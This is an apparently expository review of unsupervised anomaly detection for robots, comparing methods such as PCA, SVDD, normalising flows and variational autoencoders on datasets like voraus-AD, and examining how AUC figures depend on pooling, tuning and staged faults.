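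| Method | Score of (4, 2) | Score of (9, 9) | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, one component | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | (4, 2) |
| k-means, one centre | 1.41 | 8.49 | 2.83 | (9, 9) |
| k-means, two centres | 2.00 | 7.07 | 1.41 | Both |
| Nearest neighbour, *k* = 1 | 1.41 | 5.66 | 1.41 | (9, 9) |
| SVDD, no kernel | 1.41 | 8.49 | 2.83 | (9, 9) |
| SVDD, Gaussian kernel | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.83 | Both |
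| Convex hull | 1.41 | 5.66 | 0 | Both |

The hull looks like the safest choice here partly because the normal points fill the whole line. Suppose instead that a component is always either idle, with readings close to (1, 1), or busy, with readings close to (5, 5). Normal operation then never produces a reading of (3, 3). That reading still lies inside the hull, and PCA rebuilds it perfectly, so both methods accept it. One-centre k-means puts its centre there, so it rates (3, 3) as the most normal reading possible. Nearest neighbours and two-centre k-means flag it.

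Overall results therefore depend on which anomalies the test set contains. With the five normal points as the normal half of the test set, PCA has an AUC of 1 on anomalies like (4, 2) and 0.5 on anomalies like (9, 9). One-centre k-means has an AUC of 0.4 on the first type and 1 on the second. If three quarters of the anomalies are like (4, 2), PCA has the higher overall AUC, 0.875 compared with 0.55. If three quarters are like (9, 9), k-means has the higher overall AUC, 0.85 compared with 0.625.

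This may help explain PCA's success on the robot. Many of the ToBi faults break a relationship between signals. When the speech recogniser leaks memory, for example, its memory use climbs while its other counters stay about the same, which is a departure like (4, 2). When a guest talks more than usual, the counters may all rise together. That moves the data along the line, and PCA correctly raises no alarm. But PCA would miss a fault that raised every counter in the usual proportions. This explanation is a conjecture, and simpler ones are possible, such as the autoencoder having too little normal data to learn from.

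An engineer could run several methods side by side, as Hornung and colleagues did with their maps and compression step, but the false alarms would add up. Six detectors that each flag 1 percent of normal windows would together flag nearly 6 percent if their mistakes were independent.

### Choosing settings with labels that operators lack

All these methods train only on normal data, but someone still has to choose the kernel, the scaling and the number of components, centres or neighbours. Choosing the settings with the highest AUC requires labelled failures, which an operator with a new robot doesn't have.

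The earlier industrial work by the same group gives an idea of how much choice is involved. Jove, Casteleiro-Roca and Quintián, in *Detección de anomalías basada en técnicas inteligentes*, trained detectors on normal data from a plant that mixes two components into a material for wind turbine blades. Jove Pérez lists the settings tried for this plant and the best result for each method:

| Method | Settings tried | Best setting | AUC | Training time |
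|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate convex hull | 5 to 10,000 projections; λ of 0.9, 1 or 1.1 | 10,000 projections, λ = 1 | 0.982 | 15 minutes |
| PCA | 1 to 10 components | 5 components, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.975 | 3 seconds |
| Autoencoder | 1 to 9 hidden neurons | 9 neurons, raw data | 0.958 | 230 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 0 to 5 percent outliers | 5 percent, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.956 | 2.6 minutes |

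Three of the four best settings are at the upper end of the range tried, so a wider search might have changed the ranking. PCA came second, less than 0.01 behind the leader, and took 3 seconds to train, which would be a good reason to prefer it on a robot whose software changes every week.

Choosing the best of many results also overstates a method's performance. Combining ten numbers of components with three ways of preparing the data gives 30 versions of PCA. Suppose all 30 had a true AUC of 0.80, and chance moved each measured value up or down by about 0.03. If these errors were independent, the best of the 30 would measure about 0.86 on average. In practice the gain is smaller, because versions tested on the same data tend to have similar errors, but it doesn't disappear. A method with more settings also has more chances of a lucky result.

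Choosing the settings separately for each type of anomaly makes the problem worse. The resulting table shows how well a detector can find memory leaks if an engineer has tuned it for them, but an engineer who knew to expect a leak could watch the memory counter instead.

Such comparisons are still useful because they show what each method can achieve. If the best of 30 versions of a method finds hardly any timing faults, an engineer can drop it for that purpose without wondering whether another setting would have worked. A high score is much less informative, because it shows only that a good setting exists. The results of such a search are best read as upper limits, and an operator who must choose a setting without knowing which works best should expect to do worse.

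An engineer can make some choices without data from failures. For example, they can keep enough principal components to account for 95 percent of the variance in the normal data. For SVDD, they can choose *C* so that a fixed share of normal windows lies outside the boundary. Wienke and Wrede did something similar with their baseline, but they chose the elastic net partly because it gave the best detection results, which they could have measured only with labelled faults.

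Researchers can also create artificial failures. According to *Comparative Study of One-Class Based Anomaly Detection Techniques* (2020), artificial outliers are necessary because nobody knows how the real anomalies of a plant will behave. For the mixing plant, the researchers altered 5 percent of the data by 25 percent. How the outliers are generated can determine which method performs best. For example, PCA is suited to anomalies like (4, 2), which come from changing only one signal, but not to anomalies like (9, 9), which come from raising all the signals together.

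A stricter test on the ToBi recordings would tune each method on some fault types and measure its AUC on the others. For instance, researchers could tune every method on the two leaks and test it on the delayed object recogniser and the arm's unnecessary movements. This still uses labels, but it is closer to the situation of an operator who has seen a few failures and needs to detect a different kind.

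### What has to match before the AUCs can be compared

Several differences in method could make the AUCs of Quintián and colleagues higher than the 0.650 that Wienke and Wrede obtained in 2016, even without any improvement in detection.

Wienke and Wrede scored every component once a second and pooled the results into a single ROC curve. Pooling can lower the AUC even if every detector works perfectly on its own component. Suppose one detector scores two normal seconds 1 and 2 and a faulty second 3, and another scores two normal seconds 10 and 20 and a faulty second 30. Each has an AUC of 1. In the pooled data, the faulty second with a score of 3 ranks below the normal seconds at 10 and 20, so the AUC falls to 0.75. The average of the two separate AUCs would still be 1.

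The results also depend on which seconds are scored. For their results by fault, Wienke and Wrede used only the time slices that contained the fault and only the components it affected. This is an easier test than searching the entire robot for all 11 faults. It is also unclear how to label the seconds after a fault ends, since Wienke and colleagues allowed up to 20 seconds for the system to recover. A detector that flags those seconds may be right even if they are labelled "normal".

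Wienke and Wrede trained on the ten fault-free runs and tested on the 33 runs with faults. Splitting individual readings at random would put near-copies of the test data into the training set and probably raise the AUC. Similarly, taking the minimum and maximum for scaling from the whole data set would leak information about the failures into the preparation of the normal data.

The detectors also need the same task and inputs. A detector that receives only the resource counters, for example, lacks the context that the messages provide. Distinguishing one known type of fault from normal operation is easier than finding any of 11 types at a single threshold.

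Some methods, including the rule that Michelena and colleagues used for k-means, label each item as normal or abnormal without giving it a graded score. The ROC curve then has only one point between its two ends, and the AUC is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of normal items that the detector accepts. A detector that catches 60 percent of the abnormal items with 10 percent false alarms therefore gets an AUC of 0.75. Its AUC could be higher or lower if it were calculated from the underlying distances.

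These details affect comparisons between studies much more than comparisons within one. If Quintián and colleagues treated all six methods alike, PCA's lead over the other five is informative, even though its AUC can't be compared directly with the 2016 figure.

### An SVDD for sounds and vibrations

SVDD measures distance from the centre equally in all directions, which is a weakness because normal data usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Robots via Mahalanobis SVDD with Audio-IMU Fusion*, replace the ordinary distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which Wienke and Wrede had applied to prediction errors. The boundary becomes an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where normal data vary most.

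The five points on the line have a variance of 4 along the diagonal and 0 across it. Dividing by zero is impossible, so Yang and colleagues add 0.001 to the variance in every direction. The normal point (5, 5) then has a distance of 1.41, while the abnormal points (9, 9) and (4, 2) have distances of 4.24 and 44.7. Both lie outside the normal range, and no kernel is needed.

Yang and colleagues built their detector for wheeled robots whose cameras and laser scanners may fail in bad light or weather. It uses two microphones and an inertial measurement unit, a movement sensor from which they took only the vertical velocity. Each two-second window contains 8,820 sound readings from each microphone and 400 velocity readings. One neural network compresses the sound and another compresses the movement data. Cross-attention then lets the features of each signal influence how the detector weighs those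 of the other. The detector reduces each window to 32 numbers and uses them to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

Training a network together with an SVDD boundary means minimising the boundary's size, and the network can make it smallest by turning every recording into the same 32 numbers. All windows then have the same score and the detector is useless. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues also train the network to rebuild the original sound and movement from the compressed features, which is impossible if those features are the same for every recording. They estimate the mean and covariance from the most compact subset of each training batch, so that a few odd noises in the normal data don't distort the ellipsoid.

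The final score is the Mahalanobis distance plus a small share of the reconstruction error. For a typical training window, that share is only about 1 percent of the distance, so the reconstruction error is useful mainly in training.

The team recorded two hours of normal driving indoors and outdoors, in 21 sequences. They trained on 15 whole sequences and kept six for testing. The abnormal recordings contain collisions with doors, walls, kerbs, furniture and pedestrians, as well as simulated wheel faults. These are the AUCs for five of the nine methods they compared:

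| Method | All anomalies | Collisions | Wheel faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.905 | 0.797 | 0.965 |
| SVDD | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.968 |
| Autoencoder | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| SVDD on learned features | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| Mahalanobis SVDD on learned features | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.955 |

An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high score to items it can isolate in a few splits. The fourth method uses the same network as the fifth, including the rebuilding step, but with an ordinary sphere.

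The new method has the highest overall AUC and is the best at detecting collisions, but plain SVDD from 2004 and the isolation forest are both better at detecting wheel faults. This robot and its sensors differ from the earlier ones, but the best method again depends on the type of anomaly.

The size of the overall lead is a little uncertain. If all three columns use the same normal windows, each method's overall AUC must be a weighted average of its other two AUCs. For most of the methods, the figures are consistent with collisions making up about 35 percent of the abnormal test windows. With that share, the new method's overall AUC would be about 0.966 instead of 0.970. The autoencoder's overall AUC is higher than both of its other AUCs, which is impossible for a weighted average. The new method would still lead by about 0.01.

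Yang and colleagues also report that their detector caught 97.5 percent of abnormal windows and that 87.7 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures depend on labelled failures, because the team gave every method the threshold that produced its best F1 score, a measure that weighs missed anomalies and false alarms equally. The team did this because some of the rival methods have no rule for setting a threshold. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but tuning other settings can still raise it. The team chose the weights in the training objective by trial and error, and found that 32 features gave better results than fewer or more.

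In normal use, the method sets its threshold at the score that 5 percent of the training windows exceed, so it needs no failure data. At one window every two seconds, this would give about 90 false alarms an hour even if new data were exactly like the training data. An operator would need to raise the threshold or require several windows in a row to exceed it before an alarm sounds. Either change would miss some of the briefer collisions.

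Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which ones mattered. Without sound, the true-positive rate fell from 97.5 to 64.4 percent. Without the movement sensor it fell only to 96.3 percent, so detection depended mostly on the microphones. Removing the rebuilding step lowered the share of alarms that were correct to 81.7 percent.

They also tested the method on MIMII, a public collection of sounds from factory machines. The method's average AUC over slide rails, fans and pumps was 0.815, compared with 0.716 for the version with an ordinary sphere and 0.621 for plain SVDD. All the methods did worse than on the robot, but the advantage over the simpler methods was much larger. The isolation forest averaged 0.362, which is worse than guessing, because it usually rated faulty machines as more normal than healthy ones.

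The new detector's AUC of 0.970 is far above the 0.650 for ToBi, but the tasks have little in common. A collision makes a noise and shakes the robot, while most of ToBi's faults left its body undisturbed. Uneven ground and small obstacles also produce noise and shaking, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these can cause false alarms, because the system cannot distinguish a harmless bump from damage.

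## Staged disturbances of a pick-and-place arm

Accidents like the loose screw in ToBi's gripper are too rare to fill a test set. Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues instead disturbed a robot arm on purpose, in 12 ways across 755 runs, and published the recordings in 2024 with *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*.

The arm is a Yu-Cobot, a six-jointed robot that can work alongside people. In each run it uses its camera to find a can on a conveyor belt, picks the can up with a vacuum gripper and puts it down at a fixed spot on the other side. Between recordings the arm puts the can back at a random position, so normal runs vary as they would in a factory. A run lasts about 11 seconds. The data set has 130 signals, recorded 500 times a second, which makes about 715,000 numbers per run. The signals include the commanded and measured position of each joint, its torque,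 and the current and voltage of its motor. All come from the robot itself, so a factory would not have to add sensors.

The team first recorded 948 normal runs for training, just under three hours of movement. For the test set, they alternated between 419 normal runs and the 755 abnormal ones. They let the robot warm up for half an hour before each recording session. Without these precautions, a detector might have scored well just by picking up differences in the recording day or the gearbox temperature.

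### Twelve kinds of disturbance

Robots like this one stop by themselves when something goes badly wrong, so the team chose disturbances too slight to trigger the built-in safety system.

| Anomaly | How the team staged it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the arm | Attached 115, 231 or 500 grams to one of the six joints | 156 |
| Extra friction | Strapped foam across a joint, at two strengths | 144 |
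| Miscommutation | Miscalibrated one motor in its firmware, so that it produced less torque from the same current | 89 |
| Wrong can weight | Used six weights between 41 and 448 grams instead of the normal 241 | 80 |
| Lost can | Opened the gripper during the movement | 74 |
| Collision with foam | Put foam blocks of two sizes in the way | 72 |
| Collision with a cable | Hung one of two types of cable in the way | 48 |
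| Unstable platform | Released the platform's brakes and put foam under it, at three levels | 37 |
| Collision with cardboard | Put an empty carton in the way | 22 |
| Wrong gripping position | Added a delay to the robot's program | 12 |
| Missed grip | Switched the gripper off | 11 |
| Cable on the arm | Fastened a cable along the arm with cable ties | 10 |

The team used friction and miscommutation to simulate wear, which they found hard to stage because it had to appear quickly and leave no lasting damage. They treated mechanical and electrical wear separately. A worn gearbox needs more torque for the same movement, and a worn motor needs more current for the same torque. In both cases the controller compensates, so the arm still follows its path.

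### How MVT-Flow scores a run

The team's own detector, MVT-Flow, is a normalising flow. This is a neural network that converts data into another form by steps that can all be reversed. Training adjusts the network until normal runs come out looking like random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood of a run *x* then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

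p(*x*) = p_Z(*z*) · |det ∂*z*/∂*x*|, with *z* = f(*x*)

Here f is the network, p_Z is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

Suppose the only signal is a joint's torque, which at some moment is normally 50 newton metres, with a standard deviation of 5. The right conversion is *z* = (*x* − 50)/5. This scales the signal by 1/5, so the formula multiplies the likelihood of *z* by 1/5. A reading of 50 becomes 0 and has a likelihood of 0.399 × 1/5, or 0.080. A reading of 65 becomes 3 and has a likelihood of 0.0044 × 1/5, or 0.0009, about 90 times lower.

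The determinant also stops the network from turning every run into 0, the most likely value, and so giving every run a perfect score. Yang and colleagues prevented the same kind of collapse by making their network rebuild its input. In a flow, squeezing the data lowers the determinant, which adds to the loss. If the network multiplies the deviation from 50 by *a*, the average training loss in the example is ½ · 25*a*² − ln *a*, which is lowest at *a* = 1/5.

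For a whole run, MVT-Flow keeps 100 readings a second, pads all runs to the same length and sends them through four blocks. Each block works as follows:

1. It shuffles the 130 signals into a fixed random order and splits them into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂.
2. A small network reads *x*₁ and calculates a scale *s*₁ and a shift *t*₁ for every number in the other half, which becomes *y*₂ = *x*₂ · exp(*s*₁) + *t*₁.
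3. A second network reads *y*₂ and does the same for the first half, which becomes *y*₁ = *x*₁ · exp(*s*₂) + *t*₂.

The steps are reversible because *y*₂ is enough to recalculate *s*₂ and *t*₂ and recover *x*₁, which in turn gives *x*₂. The logarithm of the determinant is simply the sum of all the scales. Apart from a constant, the anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

score = ½‖*z*‖² − Σ *s*

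The blocks let the detector learn how signals depend on one another. Suppose a joint's torque is normally twice its motor current, give or take 0.1. The network can learn to multiply the torque by 10 and subtract 20 times the current. A current of 3 with a torque of 6.1 then gives 61 − 60 = 1, which adds 0.5 to the score. The same current with a torque of 5 gives 50 − 60 = −10, which adds 50. Unlike PCA, a well-fitted flow also gives a low likelihood to a current and torque that are both far too high but in the usual proportion.

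The small networks slide along the time axis, and their first layer takes in 13 values spread over about a quarter of a second, so the detector can respond to a brief jolt as well as to unusual levels. To find out when something went wrong, engineers can calculate how strongly each moment affects the score. In one example with a foam block, this effect peaked at the collision. When the arm lost its can, the peak came somewhat later, because the missing weight mainly affected the movement that followed.

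### Results for each anomaly

MVT-Flow had a mean AUC of 0.936 over the 12 types of anomaly. The best earlier method was a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as a series of hidden stages and checks whether the readings fit the current stage. Its mean was 0.874. LSTM-VAE, a detector developed for a robot that feeds people, had a mean of 0.867, and GANF, an earlier normalising flow, had 0.799.

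| Anomaly | MVT-Flow | Hidden Markov model | LSTM-VAE | GANF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the arm | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Extra friction | 0.966 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.764 |
| Miscommutation | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.870 |
| Wrong can weight | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.714 | 0.689 | 0.642 |
| Lost can | 0.962 | 0.888 | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| Collision with foam | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.739 |
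| Collision with a cable | 0.847 | 0.918 | 0.773 | 0.827 | 0.757 |
| Unstable platform | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.859 |
| Collision with cardboard | 0.883 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.836 |
| Wrong gripping position | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.977 | 0.866 | 0.921 |
| Missed grip | 0.953 | 0.710 | 1.000 | 0.476 | 1.000 |
| Cable on the arm | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.960 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Mean | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.800 |

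Of the seven methods tested, MVT-Flow is the best on eight types of anomaly, but the hidden Markov model is better at detecting foam, hanging cables and wrong can weights. PCA, which did very well on ToBi's software faults, detects every missed grip here but is mediocre on most other types.

The comparison was slightly uneven. Brockmann and colleagues chose the number of PCA components that gave the best results, but took GANF's settings from the GANF paper's experiments on a water treatment plant. They also ran LSTM-VAE on only ten readings a second because it had trouble with more. GANF in particular might have done better with tuning.

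### How the mix of anomalies sets the headline

Brockmann and colleagues recommend calculating the AUC for each of the 12 anomaly types and averaging the results. They advise against a single ROC curve for the whole test set, because the types with the most runs would dominate it.

When every type shares the same normal runs, each abnormal run belongs to the same number of abnormal–normal pairs and so counts equally in the pooled AUC. If type *k* has *nₖ* of the *N* abnormal runs, then

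pooled AUC = Σₖ (*nₖ*/*N*) · AUCₖ

Suppose a test set has 90 collisions, which a detector finds with an AUC of 0.99, and ten worn gearboxes, which it finds with an AUC of 0.60. The pooled AUC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, while the plain mean of the two types is 0.795. A reader who saw only the pooled AUC could not tell that the detector does little better than chance on worn gearboxes.

On the voraus-AD data, pooling barely changes MVT-Flow's result, which falls from 0.936 to 0.934. But it moves GANF ahead of LSTM-VAE, as GANF rises from 0.799 to 0.846 and LSTM-VAE falls from 0.867 to 0.840. Most of GANF's deficit in the plain mean comes from the 11 missed grips, where it did slightly worse than guessing. Those grips carry a twelfth of the weight in the plain mean but only about one sixty-ninth in the pooled figure.

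The plain mean is distorted too, because it gives one run with a cable on the arm as much influence as 16 runs with extra weight. Neither average reflects how often each type of disturbance happens in a factory. An engineer who knows roughly how often each type occurs locally can get a more useful average by weighting the types accordingly. If the engineers at a plant worried equally about wrongly filled cans and hanging cables, and about nothing else, the hidden Markov model would score 0.91 and MVT-Flow 0.85.

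The choice of severities also affects the results within each type. A can of 41 grams is much easier to tell from a normal one than a can of 230 grams would be. If the team had used only the lightest and heaviest cans, every method would probably have scored higher on "wrong can weight" without being any better.

### Later results on the same data

A much simpler detector slightly exceeded MVT-Flow's score, with a mean AUC of 0.948. In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the arm's torque sensor readings from the commanded position, velocity and acceleration of each joint. The anomaly score is the average prediction error over a run, much as in Wienke and Wrede's detector for ToBi.

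Detection performance depends heavily on which signals the network predicts. With the same commands as input, the mean AUC was 0.828 for predicting the motors' torque, which the robot only estimates, and 0.613 for predicting the joints' positions and velocities. The low figure for positions makes sense because the controller keeps the arm on its path even when something is wrong. The gap between the two kinds of torque is more surprising, but a recording of a lost can may help explain it. Brockmann and colleagues saw no effect on the motor current of the fourth joint, while that joint's torque sensor showed a short oscillation and then a lower load.

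The lead of 0.012 over MVT-Flow is not very meaningful, because 0.948 is the best score from nine combinations of inputs and targets that Petersen and colleagues tried on the labelled test set. They say that their way of grouping the signals gives a small set of options to search but does not guarantee that any given option is good. The result is still a good reason to try predicting torque before training a normalising flow.

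Petersen and colleagues also staged faults on two arms of their own and trained ordinary classifiers on some of them. On one arm, the classifiers had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 when tested on the same types of fault in the same recording session. Their AUCs were only 0.41 to 0.53, about as good as guessing, on types that were missing from the training data and recorded in another session. The change of session may explain part of the drop, but the result still supports learning from normal data when nobody can list the faults in advance.

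Another limitation of MVT-Flow, which its AUC doesn't show, is that it scores complete runs. The calculation takes 13 milliseconds, but it starts after the arm has put the can down. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (2024) tested MVT-Flow on unfinished runs of other robots. On one data set, catching 95 percent of the abnormal runs meant also flagging 72 percent of the normal ones after a tenth of the maximum run length, 23 percent after half, and 2 percent at the end. Some newer flows judge each reading as it arrives. *Temporal-Conditioned Normalizing Flows for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Baumgartner, Langseth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that calculates how likely a reading is given the ones just before it, but tests it on other kinds of data, such as readings from a water treatment plant.

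### VARADE and 125 collisions

In *VARADE*, Mascolini, Gaiardelli and colleagues (2024) wanted a detector fast enough to run on a small computer beside the robot. They used a KUKA LBR iiwa, a seven-jointed arm that moves objects on a pilot production line. Reading the arm's own data more than five times a second made its movements stutter, so they attached a motion sensor to each joint and a power meter to the supply. For training, they recorded 390 minutes of normal operation, in which the arm cycled through its 30 possible actions. During the 82-minute test, a person interfered with the moving arm 125 times to imitate sudden collisions.

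VARADE reads the last 512 time steps and predicts the next one as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². If the actual reading is *y*, the main part of its training loss is

½ (log σ² + (*y* − μ)²/σ²)

For a given error, this term is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict a large variance where it usually makes large mistakes. A second term pulls the prediction towards a standard normal distribution when the network has little information. In use, VARADE ignores the predicted mean and takes the variance as the anomaly score. Mascolini and colleagues chose this because a network small enough for their hardware predicted the readings too poorly for its errors to be useful. The choice is slightly risky because training includes no collisions, so the network is not guaranteed to predict a large variance when one happens.

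It worked better than the alternatives they tried. The speeds are decisions per second on two small computers made by Nvidia:

| Detector | AUC | Speed, Jetson Xavier NX | Speed, Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARADE | 0.844 | 14.9 | 26.5 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Recurrent network that predicts the next reading | 0.719 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.718 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
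| Boosted decision trees | 0.655 | 20.6 | 44.1 |
| Isolation forest | 0.629 | 4.6 | 10.7 |

On the slower computer, VARADE makes a decision every 67 milliseconds, which is fast enough to stop an arm while it is still pushing against someone. The autoencoder takes almost half a second. But at VARADE's rate of 14.9 decisions a second, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 540 false alarms an hour.

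The AUC of 0.844 and MVT-Flow's 0.936 measure different things. Mascolini and colleagues scored individual moments, so a detector that reacts late to a collision, or recovers late from it, scores lower even if it detects every collision. They also tested only collisions. MVT-Flow's AUCs for collisions alone are between 0.847 and 0.883.

### Whether staged disturbances resemble production faults

*Robotic Arm Dataset (RoAD)* (2023), also from the VARADE team, likewise describes labelled production failures as very hard to obtain. Staged failures are the obvious substitute, but how well they work depends on the fault.

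Collisions are probably the most realistic of the staged disturbances. An arm that hits a person's hand responds to the force, whether or not the person meant to be there. But someone who causes a collision on purpose chooses the moment and takes care not to get hurt, so the test may contain few hard blows or trapped fingers. The collisions also happened about every 39 seconds. That frequency doesn't affect the AUC, but it would make any count of correct alarms look far better than it would on a line with one collision a month.

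The results on gripping errors are more doubtful because the staging itself may leave traces in the data. Brockmann and colleagues produced missed grips by switching the gripper off, and four of the seven methods, including plain PCA and nearest neighbours, detected these perfectly. One of the 130 signals is the current of the robot's input and output circuits. If the gripper's control signal affects that current, the methods may have detected that the gripper was off rather than that the can was missing. If a dirty suction cup caused the missed grip, the gripper would still be on. The wrong gripping positions came from a delay in the robot's program, and a detector could respond to the delay itself. With a worn conveyor belt, the can would be in the wrong place but the program would run on time. Rerunning the tests on the same data, without the suspicious signals and with the timing aligned,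 could settle this.

Experimenters also choose which disturbances to include. Petersen and colleagues simulated 37,500 runs with faults and discarded 5,138 of them because the fault left no measurable trace. They wanted every label to match a physical effect, and they acknowledge that this favours faults that are easier to detect. Brockmann and colleagues instead left out anything the safety system would catch, so their AUCs may be lower than they would be for a natural mix of mild and severe events.

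Wear is the least convincing of the staged disturbances. The strapped-on foam makes the motor work harder, as a worn gearbox would, but the added friction appears suddenly between runs, at one of two fixed strengths. Friction from real wear may take months to build up, while the temperature, the tools and the robot's program also change. Distinguishing an arm with foam from the same arm an hour earlier doesn't test whether a detector can separate slow wear from those other changes.

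## Subtle failures in plugging, screwing and polishing

The pick-and-place arm moves mostly through empty air, so an unexpected force is a clear sign of trouble. When a robot's job is to push, twist or rub, large forces are normal and a failure may change them only slightly. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues tested one detector on three such jobs in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*.

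For plugging, an arm grasped a plug and pushed it into a connector on an electric stove, using a policy learned from human demonstrations. For screwing, an arm picked up screws and drove them into a car battery housing at preset positions. For polishing, an arm pressed a sanding tool against an aluminium casting while a controller regulated the force. The team recorded 20 normal and 50 abnormal runs of plugging, 140 normal and 40 abnormal runs of screwing, and 30 normal and 50 abnormal runs of polishing. The recordings contain the forces and torques at the robot's hand and the positions, velocities and torques of its joints, sampled 500 times a second.

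For polishing, the team trained the detector on parts that were already polished, so the rough surface the robot starts with counts as an anomaly. The robot is supposed to keep polishing until the anomaly score falls below the threshold.

### A variational autoencoder with a limit for each signal

The detector is a variational autoencoder. A plain autoencoder compresses each window into a single code, which is a short list of numbers, and rebuilds the window from it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the single code with a range of codes. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ. The program draws a random value *z* = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the window from *z*. Because the draw varies, neighbouring codes have to produce similar windows.

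Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

Here *x* is the window and *x̂* the rebuilt version, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard Gaussian. A mean of 0 with a spread of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a mean of 2 with a spread of 0.5 adds 2.3. Without this penalty, the network could shrink every spread towards zero and become a plain autoencoder. Grambow and colleagues print the penalty without the ½ and with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising that version would reward codes far from the Gaussian.

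The encoder reduces each sliding window of 100 readings, or 0.2 seconds, to 15 numbers. To set the thresholds, the team ran the trained network on normal data that was not used in training and calculated each signal's average absolute error in every window. The largest of these errors became the signal's threshold. Suppose the force errors in three normal windows are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 newtons, and the torque errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 newton metres. The thresholds are then 1.2 newtons and 0.05 newton metres. A new window with a force error of 0.9 and a torque error of 0.08 exceeds the torque threshold but not the force threshold.

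This rule needs no failure data, but each threshold depends on a single extreme window. One clumsy but successful run can raise it permanently, and a recording without any clumsy runs can leave it too low. Engineers can add a tolerance to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more failures.

Grambow and colleagues found no clear link between the cause of a failure and the signals that the network reconstructed poorly, so separate thresholds may not help to diagnose the failure. When something was in the wrong place, the errors often appeared in signals unrelated to the position of the hand.

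### AUC by failure

| Task | Failure | How the team staged it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging | Human push | Pushed the robot's wrist during the movement | 1.00 |
| Plugging | Misaligned plug | Rotated the plug so that it stood upright | 0.98 |
| Plugging | Displaced target | Moved the workpiece | 0.78 |
| Plugging | Wrong connector | Used a smaller, incompatible connector | 0.98 |
| Plugging | Missing plug | Had the robot grasp nothing, or an object such as a pen | 0.99 |
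| Screwing | Missing screw | Left the pickup position empty | 0.51 |
| Screwing | Blocked hole | Put an obstruction in the way of the screw | 0.95 |
| Screwing | Misalignment | Made the screwdriver miss the hole and touch the casing | 0.99 |
| Screwing | Missing thread | Used a hole without a thread | 0.93 |
| Polishing | Human push | Pushed the robot's wrist during polishing | 0.94 |
| Polishing | Rough surface | Used an unpolished part | 0.24 |
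| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | Used the wrong grit | 0.16 |
| Polishing | Displaced part | Moved the part by less than 3 centimetres | 0.17 |
| Polishing | Simulated defect | Put a rigid obstacle on the surface | 0.82 |

The abstract reports AUCs above 0.93 for plugging and screwing failures "such as incorrect or misaligned parts and obstructed targets". This is accurate for those examples, but the abstract leaves out the displaced target and the missing screw. The plain mean AUC over the types of failure, which Brockmann and colleagues recommend, is 0.95 for plugging, 0.85 for screwing and 0.47 for polishing, and it is 0.75 over all 14 types.

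Even the AUC of 0.78 for the displaced target may overstate performance. In a separate test on this failure, Grambow and colleagues compared windows of 50, 100 and 500 readings. The 500-reading window had an AUC of 0.78, the same as in the main results, while the two shorter windows had mean AUCs below 0.4. The team reports a standard window of 100 readings, so the main result may come from the 500-reading window instead. If so, the team would have needed labelled failures to find out that the longer window worked better.

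More training data did not always help. On the plugging task, the AUC was 0.73 with two demonstrations, 0.85 with five and 0.86 with ten, but fell to 0.78 with 15 or 20. Grambow and colleagues suggest that the extra demonstrations made the normal data more varied, so failures were harder to distinguish. With so few demonstrations, the result may also depend on which ones the team included.

### Failures that look more normal than normal data

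The AUC of 0.24 for the rough surface is far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the detector picked up some difference between rough and polished surfaces but usually scored the rough ones as less anomalous. Reversing the scores would raise this AUC to 0.76 but lower the AUC for a human push from 0.94 to 0.06. An operator without labelled failures would also have no reason to reverse the scores.

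If rough surfaces usually score lower than polished ones, a low score does not indicate that the work is finished, and the polishing robot may stop too early.

Grambow and colleagues attribute the poor results to high variance combined with less distinct changes in contact. The force in normal polishing had an average variance of 28 square newtons, compared with 3 in normal plugging, so ordinary variation can easily hide a small deviation. With the rough surface and the displaced part, the force had the same average range and variance as in normal polishing.

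This explains only part of the result. Normal screwing also had a variance of 28, yet the detector found three of the four screwing failures easily. If normal variation only hid a failure, the AUC would be close to 0.5, not 0.16. Something must have made the abnormal windows easier to rebuild than the normal ones.

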